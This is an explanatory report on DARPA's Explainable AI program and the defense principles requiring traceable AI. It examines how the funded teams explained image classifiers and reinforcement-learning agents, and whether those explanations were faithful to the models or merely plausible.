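# The DARPA Explainable AI program and the defense principles requiring traceable AI

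## What DARPA, the Pentagon and NATO asked of AI systems

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into how to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. An explanation can be a sentence, a heat map laid over a photograph or a handful of similar examples, and it can come from the system itself or from a separate tool. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military, ran a program called Explainable AI, or XAI, from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain their outputs to users. Matt Turek of DARPA reported in a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies.

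Defense principles soon included a similar requirement. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists "traceable" among them, meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. NATO adopted six principles in 2021, including "Explainability and Traceability". Both sets still apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the Pentagon's current approach, Responsible AI, as its way of implementing the 2020 principles, and NATO's revised strategy refers back to its six.

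"Explain" and "understand" are vague words. An explanation can satisfy a user and still leave them with a false belief about the system, so it matters a lot whether DARPA, the Pentagon and NATO ruled that out.

### Why learned models are opaque

Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps to use as the basis for an explanation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the XAI program, recounts that these early programs were too expensive to build and proved brittle in the real world. Machine learning systems worked better but were more opaque.

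In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A deep neural network arranges those numbers in layers. In the progress report *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, program manager Gunning (2017) describes how, as such a network learns to classify images, units in the first layer come to respond to simple shapes, units in later layers to more complex structures, and the last ones to abstract concepts. Engineers do not assign these roles. An engineer could print every number in the network and redo the arithmetic behind an output, yet still not know whether a wheel or a shadow determined it. Systems that act rather than classify are no easier to understand. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the eleven teams, say it is impossible to understand directly how any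 reasonably complex agent of this kind gets from observations to actions.

Secrecy can also make a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions that a company owns and keeps secret. DARPA was concerned with complexity, which disclosure alone does not remove. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, point out that even the old logical systems did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is often not a sufficient explanation.

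### The analyst and the operator

DARPA designed the program mainly for end users who depend on a system's decisions but did not build it, rather than for engineers debugging their own models. The call for proposals gives two examples. The first is an intelligence analyst whose software sifts a huge stream of images and reports and recommends some for a closer look. The analyst must throw out the false alarms, notice when the model's accuracy drifts, and decide what to cite as evidence. The second is an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, and must decide which future missions to give it, including some under conditions its designers never planned for.

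DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI systems. Trust was meant to match how well the system worked, so an explanation that made an operator trust a bad drone more would have failed. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides for a meeting with prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the user's needs as questions to the machine: why it did that, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error.

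The 2017 progress report illustrates the goal with an image classifier. A current classifier outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. A future one would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and show a picture of a telling feature. The added detail is more informative provided that the classifier used those features to reach its answer.

### A tank in the snow

In an invented example, an explanation convinces an analyst without showing why the model gave its answer. The analyst uses a classifier that labels photographs. Most of the tank photographs in its training data happened to contain snow and most of the others did not, so the model learned to respond to snow. It correctly labels a new photograph of a tank in a snowy field "tank". A separate tool then explains the label with a heat map that highlights the gun barrel in red. The analyst knows what tanks look like, finds this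 convincing, and rates the explanation six out of seven for clarity and usefulness.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Here it is close to nil, because the snow led to the label. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful, and the barrel is very convincing. User satisfaction is the analyst's own rating, the six out of seven. It often rises and falls with plausibility, but a person can believe an explanation and still mark it down for being long-winded. The heat map is also a post hoc explanation, because it was made after the output by a method separate from the computation that produced the label.

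The classifier's label was correct, so the misleading heat map does no harm until photographs arrive from a desert. The analyst believes the classifier recognizes tanks by their gun barrels, and so takes the lack of alerts to mean that there are no tanks. A faithful heat map would have highlighted the snow, showing what the classifier actually relied on. The analyst might have rated that map two out of seven because it looked foolish, but it would have been far more useful.

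In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility and criticized many researchers for conflating the two. They worried that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argued that asking people cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

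Better decisions do not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the heat map has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. The analyst's tool could help in the same way. Usefulness is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, which is why the two should be kept separate when reading DARPA's aims. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that a person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct.

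Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They want to know when a method is faithful enough for a given use. Faithfulness also cannot be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests that are based on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

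### Eleven teams and a four-year schedule

DARPA published its call on 10 August 2016 and took proposals until 1 November. Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, the eleven developer teams DARPA picked would together cost about $9 million to $22 million a year.

Each developer team had to deliver an explainable model and an explanation interface through which users could see and question the model's reasons. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), was to gather what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation, advise the developers, and help work out what to measure. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent government evaluator.

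The work covered two problem areas, data analytics for the analyst and autonomy for the operator. In data analytics, a model classifies events in a mixture of video, images and text. In autonomy, a system learns to act in a simulated mission by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. According to Gunning and Aha, teams led by the University of California, Berkeley, Charles River Analytics and UCLA worked on both areas. Oregon State University, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and Carnegie Mellon worked only on autonomy, while SRI International, Raytheon BBN, the University of Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers worked only on data analytics.

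Phase 1 ran for 18 months from May 2017, and each team demonstrated its system on test problems of its own choosing. The first formal evaluations came in the fall of 2018. Phase 2 was to last 30 months. In the call, DARPA planned to use this phase to compare all the developers in an area on common problems defined by the government evaluator. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing Phase 2 more loosely, as evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator selected. The difference matters because scores on separate problems are weak evidence of which method explains better. At the end, the teams were to hand over software that others could build on, which the program's DARPA web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calls a toolkit library.

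The stated aims do not include the word "faithful". Gunning and Aha held that evaluators must judge an explanation by how it helps users, and they measured users' satisfaction, understanding and performance. Some developers also aimed for accuracy. The Berkeley team listed among its main challenges generating accurate explanations of model behavior and selecting those most useful to a user.

### The assumed trade-off

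In the call, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between performance, meaning how accurately a model predicts, and explainability. Its slides showed this on a graph, with deep learning at the top left, accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of readable yes-or-no questions, at the bottom right. DARPA wanted methods that would make models more explainable without making them less accurate, which Druce and colleagues described as the program's fundamental goal.

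The graph was not based on data. Gunning labeled its explainability axis "notional", and Turek kept that label when he showed the trade-off again in 2021. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off a myth. She objected that the axes have no units and that it is unclear which algorithms anyone would compare to draw the graph, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would prove little. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when the researchers could understand a model, spot errors in the data and fix them. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate.

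Later work mostly supports Rudin's view that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it finds some loss of accuracy in particular cases. Rudin and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), found no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, but conceded that very small models almost always lose accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models outperformed interpretable ones by a limited margin, and a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, still presents accuracy and interpretability as tending to move in opposite directions. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, wrote that practical guidance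 on how interpretable models compare remained limited, and so tested 16 types on 216 datasets.

Most of this evidence concerns tables of data, where each column already has a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. DARPA's problems involved video, images and simulated flight. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be larger for such complex data. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. The graph was therefore a defensible assumption for the problems DARPA had chosen, though a poor general law. If the best models must be opaque, as the graph implied, it makes sense to keep them and add explanations, but someone then has to check that the explanations are true.

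### Three strategies

DARPA suggested three ways to get explainable models, and left bidders free to combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation is a modified form of deep learning. A team might change the training data or the layers so that the network's internal features match concepts a person can name, or train a second network to write the explanation, much as other networks caption photographs. In an example from the 2017 progress report, a caption identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker and cites its black and white coloring and the red spot on its head. DARPA noted that the second network could do this without identifying the features that the first one uses. The explanation may therefore describe the bird correctly but misstate why the classifier identified it as a woodpecker. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a text generator trained on explanations people wrote learns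 mainly to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful to the model.

An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read. DARPA's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are short ordered lists of if-then rules learned from data, and models of cause and effect. In principle, such a model needs no second model to explain it, because the rules that produce the output are also the explanation. Rudin would use interpretable models for every high-stakes decision where they perform well enough. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, and hold that a claim that a model is interpretable needs checking like any other. Researchers had regarded attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs more than others, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this.

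Model induction explains a finished model without examining its internals. The explainer changes the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the pattern. With the tank photograph, it would blank out one patch after another and see which ones lowered the score. Done well, this would reveal that the snow affected the score, so a post hoc explanation can be faithful. But a simple model can match a complex model's outputs while computing them differently. In Rudin's example, a system predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. An approximation could reproduce most of the predictions using race, and a defendant could then be told that race was the reason when the original system never used it.

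DARPA also invited proposals for a looser kind of model induction, in which a system would use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of its behavior. In 2016 the agency may not have meant "plausible" in the sense that researchers later gave it, but a bidder could have offered the glowing gun barrel as this kind of explanation.

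## How the DARPA teams explained image and text classifiers

The teams that worked on classifiers built several kinds of explanation, including heat maps, written sentences and small sets of photographs. All of these can look convincing, but they differ in how much they draw on the classifier's own computation. That difference largely determines whether an analyst can be shown a false reason, such as the gun barrel in the snowy photograph.

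### Random masking

One can test whether part of an image matters to a classifier by hiding that part and running the classifier again. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, builds a general method on this idea. DARPA partly funded the work, and the three researchers were at Boston University, which belonged to the Berkeley team. RISE needs no access to the classifier's internals, only a way to submit images and read the scores.

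The method starts from one image and one label, such as the snowy photograph and "tank". A program draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and randomly switches each cell on or off. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, softens the edges between cells and shifts the result by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens every cell that is off, and the classifier scores the darkened image. The program repeats these steps with thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, two common networks. The coarse grid keeps the task manageable. If each pixel switched separately, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would allow $2^{50{,}176}$ masks, and tiny changes in the mask could change the score substantially.

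The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score of the images in which that pixel stayed visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M$ a random mask, $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, $f$ the classifier's score for the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over masks. With a limited number of masks, $N$, the program estimates this average by adding up the masks, each weighted by the score it produced:

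$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the two formulas strictly agree only for masks with hard edges. The user sees the result as a heat map in which redder pixels have higher values.

If the tank classifier gives a score of 0.9 whenever one patch of snow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden, the snow patch gets a value of 0.9. The barrel gets 0.5, because the snow is visible in half of the images that show the barrel, so the snow stands out on the map. If instead any one of four snowy patches is enough for a score of 0.9, the barrel's value rises to 0.85, because only one mask in sixteen hides all four. The snow then barely stands out. If the whole field is snowy, the map could be almost uniform. RISE therefore works best when the evidence is in one place.

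In one example in *RISE*, ResNet-50 identified a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training data might have contained few black sheep. They also applied the method to a captioning program, producing separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage".

Every value in a RISE map comes from the classifier's own scores, not from anyone's opinion about what a tank looks like. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that comparing a map with regions outlined by people cannot show whether the map is correct, since a classifier might recognize cows by the grass. They proposed deletion and insertion scores, which test a map by running the classifier again. They also admitted that RISE takes a lot of computation and sometimes produces noisy maps, especially when objects differ in size. A map shows only where the evidence is,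 so red over the snow does not show whether the snow's color, texture or brightness raised the score.

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a paper on explaining systems that locate objects in images, still presents RISE as a method for any vision model after the program's end. It describes RISE maps as noise-free, although the original RISE paper includes noisy examples, and praises them for being more consistent with human explanations. That consistency shows that a map is plausible. Petsiuk and colleagues also measured plausibility but did not accept it as proof that a map is correct.

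### Matching neurons to concepts

The Raytheon BBN team looked inside the network instead. According to Gunning and Aha, it was building a system that answers questions about images and turns the activity of individual neurons into sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". This requires identifying which neurons respond to wheels, for example. The team included researchers from MIT. A month before the program began, Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT had published a method for identifying such neurons in *Network Dissection* (2017).

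Network dissection takes a finished network and a large collection of images with labels for the things in them, mostly down to the pixel. Bau and colleagues tested each unit of a network against 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and parts of objects. A unit here is a filter that scans the whole image and outputs a coarse map of where it responds. The program runs all the images through the network and finds the level of response that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It marks the regions above that level and measures how well they overlap with the regions labeled with a concept:

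$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

$M_k$ is the region marked for unit $k$, $L_c$ is the region labeled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it, and the unit is named after the concept for which it scores highest.

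That threshold is low. If wheels cover 400 pixels in a set of images and the unit marks 200 pixels, an overlap of just 24 gives a score of 24/576, a little over 0.04. The unit then counts as a wheel detector although 88% of the pixels it marks lie elsewhere. The low threshold is partly justified because a unit that marks only 0.5% of positions cannot cover much of a concept that fills large parts of many images. Bau and colleagues also found that the ranking of networks stayed stable when they changed the threshold.

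The researchers asked people to rate the names given to units in AlexNet, an early image network. In the last layer the researchers examined, raters found 71% of the automatic names descriptive, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, which responds to simple colors and edges, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units that people could interpret.

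Another experiment by Bau and colleagues is relevant to DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They used a mathematical rotation to mix the units of one layer. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so the outputs, and therefore the accuracy, stay the same. Yet the mixed layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, so two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

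*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the low threshold and raises a more serious problem. Network dissection shows that a unit responds where there are wheels, but not whether the network's output would change without that unit. A wheel detector could fire on every photograph of a bicycle even if the label depended on the road. Justifying the word "because" in Raytheon's sentence therefore also requires evidence that the unit influenced the output. The team did look for such evidence, and its system also highlighted the image regions associated with the neurons that most influenced an answer.

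Researchers kept using the method after the program's main years. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies it to models that read chest X-rays, with diseases as the concepts, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses it to name a network's filters.

### Sentences from a second network

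A sentence is easier to read than a heat map or a list of neurons. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which one network answers a question about an image and a second network explains the answer. The second network receives the question, the answer and the image features that the first network extracted. It produces a heat map and then a sentence, one word at a time. When asked whether a plate holding a hot dog was a healthy meal, the system answered no, mentioned the hot dog and its toppings, and highlighted the hot dog.

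To train the second network, the Berkeley researchers collected almost 42,000 written reasons for answers to questions about pictures, and about 54,000 for identifying what people in photographs were doing, such as mowing a lawn. For the activity photographs, the researchers told annotators the correct activity and had them complete a sentence about how they could tell. The annotators were therefore describing how a person recognizes lawn mowing, with no reference to how a network does it. The second network learned to imitate their reasons fairly well. When the system answered correctly, judges rated its reasons as equal to or better than the human ones in 45% of cases for the questions and 38% for the activities.

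The sentence's only link to the first network is that network's answer and features, so the training rewards plausible reasons whether or not the first network relied on them. If analysts had supplied the training sentences for the tank classifier, the second network would probably mention gun barrels whenever the label was "tank".

In an earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), Park and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, from justifications, which give evidence for the decision whether or not the network used it. They wrote that their generated text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process", but thought it would be easier for end users to follow. For a photograph of a skier, their heat map from the answering stage highlighted the skis and legs, while the one from the writing stage highlighted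 different evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues, from the same DARPA team, said more bluntly that methods that train an extra model on human reasons do not produce high-fidelity explanations.

One of the experiments in *Multimodal Explanations* seems to suggest otherwise. People saw an image, a question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's own answer, and had to guess whether the system had been right, which it had been half the time. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.0% on the questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% on the activities. But the second network receives the first one's answer, so its sentence can reveal that answer. In one case the system wrongly labeled an activity as vacuuming, and the explanation justified that label. Anyone who knew the correct answer could spot the mismatch without learning how the first network had gone wrong.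 The gain could be useful to an analyst, but it is weak evidence that the sentences were faithful.

### Explaining by example

Teachers often explain a category by showing well-chosen examples of it. Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed doing the same for AI, and their Rutgers team developed the idea under the DARPA program. The general formula appears in a later paper by Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

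$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

$\Theta$ is what the user should conclude, for instance that the classifier will label this photograph "flagpole". A candidate explanation, $x$, could be a set of four training images. $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the probability that a simulated learner reaches the conclusion after seeing those images, and $P(x)$ is a preference fixed in advance, such as one for simpler explanations. $P_T$ is the probability of choosing that set. The denominator adds up the product of $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ and $P(x)$ for every candidate, so that the probabilities sum to one. The better a set of examples leads the learner to the right conclusion about the classifier, the more likely the program is to show it.

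Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied this to a classifier with 100 categories and about 100,000 training images. In one example, the classifier had labeled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The user saw four training images next to it, two of barns and two of flagpoles, all with heat maps. Each photograph has about 100 billion possible sets of four, so the program tried a random sample of up to a million. The simulated learner compares how well the photograph fits each pair of images. If the fit is 0.6 for the flagpoles and 0.1 for the barns, the learner picks "flagpole" with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The researchers counted a set as helpful if this probability was above 0.8.

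The simulated learner stands in for the user but has the same internal settings as the classifier, so the examples show which images the classifier treats as similar. They show less about how training shaped it. The program selects four images that would lead a learner to the label, but those images may have had almost no influence on the classifier during training, so a user would be mistaken to read them as the cause of the label.

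In the Rutgers experiment, the labels and heat maps shown to users came from different networks. The method needs a classifier that can compute the probability of a label from a few examples. An ordinary ResNet-50 cannot do this, so the researchers replaced its last layer with one that can, and explained the altered network's labels. They made the heat maps with the original network, by measuring how strongly each pixel supported the label that the altered network had chosen. The maps are probably not far off, because the two networks share every layer except the last.

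Those heat maps came from the same formula as the examples. Treating each pixel as a tiny example turns Bayesian teaching into RISE, and the Rutgers version differs from the original only in how it samples the random masks. RISE therefore assumes that the parts of an image that raise the classifier's score for a label will also inform a person.

The Rutgers team worked with GE Healthcare on a classifier for collapsed lungs. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) reports that radiologists could reliably predict the classifier's output. The team also tried the approach on large collections of text. An online toolkit includes the team's framework and prototypes and describes them on the page *Bayesian Teaching for XAI*.

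### A simple model that copies a deep one

The Texas A&M team used mimic learning. A deep network learns the task and makes the predictions. A second, much simpler model, such as a small decision tree, then learns to reproduce the deep network's outputs and supplies the explanations. If $f$ is the deep network and $g$ is the simple model, training $g$ minimizes the average difference between $g(x)$ and $f(x)$ over many inputs $x$.

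Gunning and Aha report that the team applied its system to images and to text from Twitter, Facebook, news sites and online health forums. Users saw heat maps and clusters of topics that showed which features predicted the output. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, 2020) describes one of the team's applications, a tool for reviewing news stories and detecting fake ones.

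The only link between the simple model and the deep network is that their answers match, so the explanation can be wrong even when they agree closely. Suppose the simple model for the tank classifier is a decision tree that can test for gun barrels, tracks and turrets, but not for snow. Snow and tanks nearly always appear together in the training photographs, so a tree that checks only for a gun barrel would reproduce almost all of the classifier's labels. It would do just as well on new photographs of the same kind. The analyst would see a clear rule with excellent agreement figures, but the rule would be wrong because the classifier relies on snow. In the desert, the tree would find tanks that the classifier missed.

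A more obvious problem is that a copy can disagree with the deep network. If the two agree on 95% of news stories, then for the other 5% the copy explains a label that the network did not assign. Petsiuk and colleagues raised a related objection to LIME, a popular tool that approximates a model near a single input with a simple weighted sum. They wrote that the approximation is fairly good close to that input but may still not be faithful if the model is sufficiently complex.

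### Readable probabilistic models

The University of Texas at Dallas team avoided the problem of copying by making its predictions directly with a readable model. It used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and more elaborate structures, to recognize activities in cooking videos and biology labs.

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of facts, such as whether a video shows a knife, a cucumber and someone slicing. To calculate how likely slicing is when a knife and a cucumber are present, it has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. A tractable model has a restricted structure that makes such sums quick to compute.

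In a tree-shaped model, the branch for clips with a knife and a cucumber might hold a probability of 0.9 for slicing. The model outputs that probability, and the branch serves as the explanation. A user who notices that the branch leaves out the peeler on the table has found a gap in the model. To support this kind of work, the Dallas team's interface let users explore and correct the model, add background knowledge and propose other explanations.

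But the system first has to find the knife in the video. According to Gunning and Aha, the team was also developing ways to combine its models with neural networks. If a neural network finds the knife, the readable model faithfully explains the step from "knife" to "slicing", but the step from pixels to "knife" stays opaque. An error like detecting snow instead of tanks would occur in the step from pixels to objects. For video and images, a readable model therefore reduces how much needs a post hoc explanation but doesn't eliminate the need for one.

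### Guided Zoom and the assumed trade-off

*Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) used explanations to correct the classifier, whereas the work described so far produced them for people. It dealt with fine-grained categories, such as bird species or aircraft variants, where the right answer is often among a network's top guesses but not first. On a data set of dog breeds, for example, the correct breed was the top guess for 86.9% of photographs and among the top five for 98.9%.

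Guided Zoom first collects evidence from the training images that the network classified correctly. For each image, it traces the score back through the network's layers to find the spot that most supported the label, and cuts out a small patch around it. It then blacks out that spot and repeats the search up to twice. For a bird, the patches might show the head, the tail and a wing. A second network learns to name the species from these patches alone.

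For each new photograph, Guided Zoom takes the first network's top three or five labels. It cuts out the patches that support each label, and the second network rates how typical they are of that species. Guided Zoom then combines the scores, weighting the first network's original scores by 0.4 and those from the three rounds of patches by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In one case, the first network labeled a photograph of a yellow-breasted chat "yellow-throated vireo", but the patches indicated the correct species.

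| Data set | Network alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Turek presented these accuracies in DARPA's 2021 briefing. Bargal and colleagues reported slightly higher figures for dogs (88.4%) and aircraft (89.1%). By Turek's figures, Guided Zoom removed about 15% of the errors on birds and about 11% on each of the other two sets. It also raised a stronger network's accuracy on birds from 86.5% to 87.6%.

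Some of the gain may come from the extra network and extra views rather than from explanation, because the comparison sets a pair of networks with close-up views against a single network without them. Turek also goes too far when he states on his slide that the method confirms the classifier is looking in the correct locations. Guided Zoom treats evidence as reasonable if it resembles the evidence behind correct answers in training. The tank classifier got its training photographs right by relying on snow, so Guided Zoom would treat snow as reasonable evidence.

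Tools helped people find this sort of hidden flaw. Carnegie Mellon's team built one for classifiers that an attacker had tampered with so that a certain pattern in an image triggers a wrong label. People used the tool to generate and test possible triggers, and they outperformed the automated detectors of September 2020.

DARPA's graph of the trade-off implied that a more explainable system would be less accurate. Guided Zoom shows that work on explanations can improve accuracy, since a technique developed for explanation made the classifier better. It does not show that accurate models can be readable, because the improved system uses two deep networks instead of one and is, if anything, harder to understand. Bau and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because rotating a layer removed most of its measured readability without changing accuracy. But this shows only that a network can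 be less readable than it needs to be. Testing the trade-off itself would have required comparing the accuracy of the Dallas team's models with that of a good deep network on the same videos, and Gunning and Aha report no such comparison.

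## How the DARPA teams explained autonomous agents

An image classifier gives one label to one photograph, so an explanation can point to something in it. An autonomous agent, such as a drone, takes thousands of actions in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. It may turn left now because going straight would leave it short of fuel ten minutes later. A heat map over the current camera image cannot show this, because the shortage has not happened and may never happen.

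In reinforcement learning, designers score what the agent does with rewards, which are positive or negative numbers. The agent learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. Many agents do this by estimating the total future reward that each action will lead to:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the immediate reward, $r_1$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 100 that is fifty steps away adds about 60 to an action's value. The agent takes the action with the highest value. If turning left has a value of 20 and going straight has a value of 14, it turns left, but the two numbers do not show whether the difference comes from fuel, a cliff or something else.

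### Reward decomposition

Designers often build the reward by adding up separate items, such as points for a delivery and penalties for a crash or for burning fuel. The agent normally receives only the sum. The Oregon State team gave it the separate items instead, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, describe. The agent learns one value $Q_c$ for each goal $c$, and adds these values up to choose an action:

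$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, a program subtracts one set of values from the other, goal by goal:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a supply drone can turn left and fly around a ridge, or go straight over it. These invented values lead it to turn left:

| Goal | Around the ridge | Over the ridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
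| Deliver the supplies | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Avoid a crash | −6 | −18 | +12 |
| Avoid detection | −4 | −12 | +8 |
| Save fuel | −21 | −8 | −13 |
| Save time | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | +6 |

The last column is the full explanation. With ten or more goals it would be tiring to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a shorter one. The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which total 13 + 3 = 16. It then adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed that total. The crash difference of 12 is not enough, but adding 8 for detection gives 20. To show why both advantages are necessary, the program drops the smaller one, which leaves 12, and finds the fewest disadvantages that outweigh it. Fuel is enough by itself, at 13. The operator would read that the drone went around the ridge because the lower risks of a crash and of detection outweighed the extra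 fuel.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, describes an earlier test with an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike. The agent had nine types of reward, one for lightning and the rest for fruit at different places. When it moved right rather than up, gains of 0.22 from three fruits outweighed all the disadvantages, which totaled 0.20. When it moved right rather than left, one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of 0.12. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single reason was enough to explain the choice.

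The numbers in the table are the ones the agent adds up to choose its action, so these explanations are faithful to its computation. They are also shallow, because a neural network produced the −18 for a crash and the table does not show what about the ridge led to that number. If the network had learned to associate snow with crashes, the operator would still see only a crash penalty.

The values can also be wrong about the future. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this in an existing method, HRA, which learns the value for each goal as if the agent will pursue only that goal from then on. On a small grid with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the separate values showed that the agent expected both gold and treasure from every move that kept the game going, though it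 never went to get the gold. The explanation accurately reflected the agent's choice and helped the researchers find the flaw, but an operator who took it as a forecast would have wrongly expected the agent to collect gold.

Erwig and colleagues had used another learning rule, SARSA, which estimates values for an agent that still makes the occasional random moves of its training. When the random moves stop, the crash penalty may still include accidents that the agent would no longer have. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore adapted a rule that updates every goal's value on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the one with the best total:

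$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the arrow means each update moves the old value toward the new one. The researchers proved that each goal's value converges to the correct one if the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the errors were close to zero on the small grid, where they could calculate the right answers.

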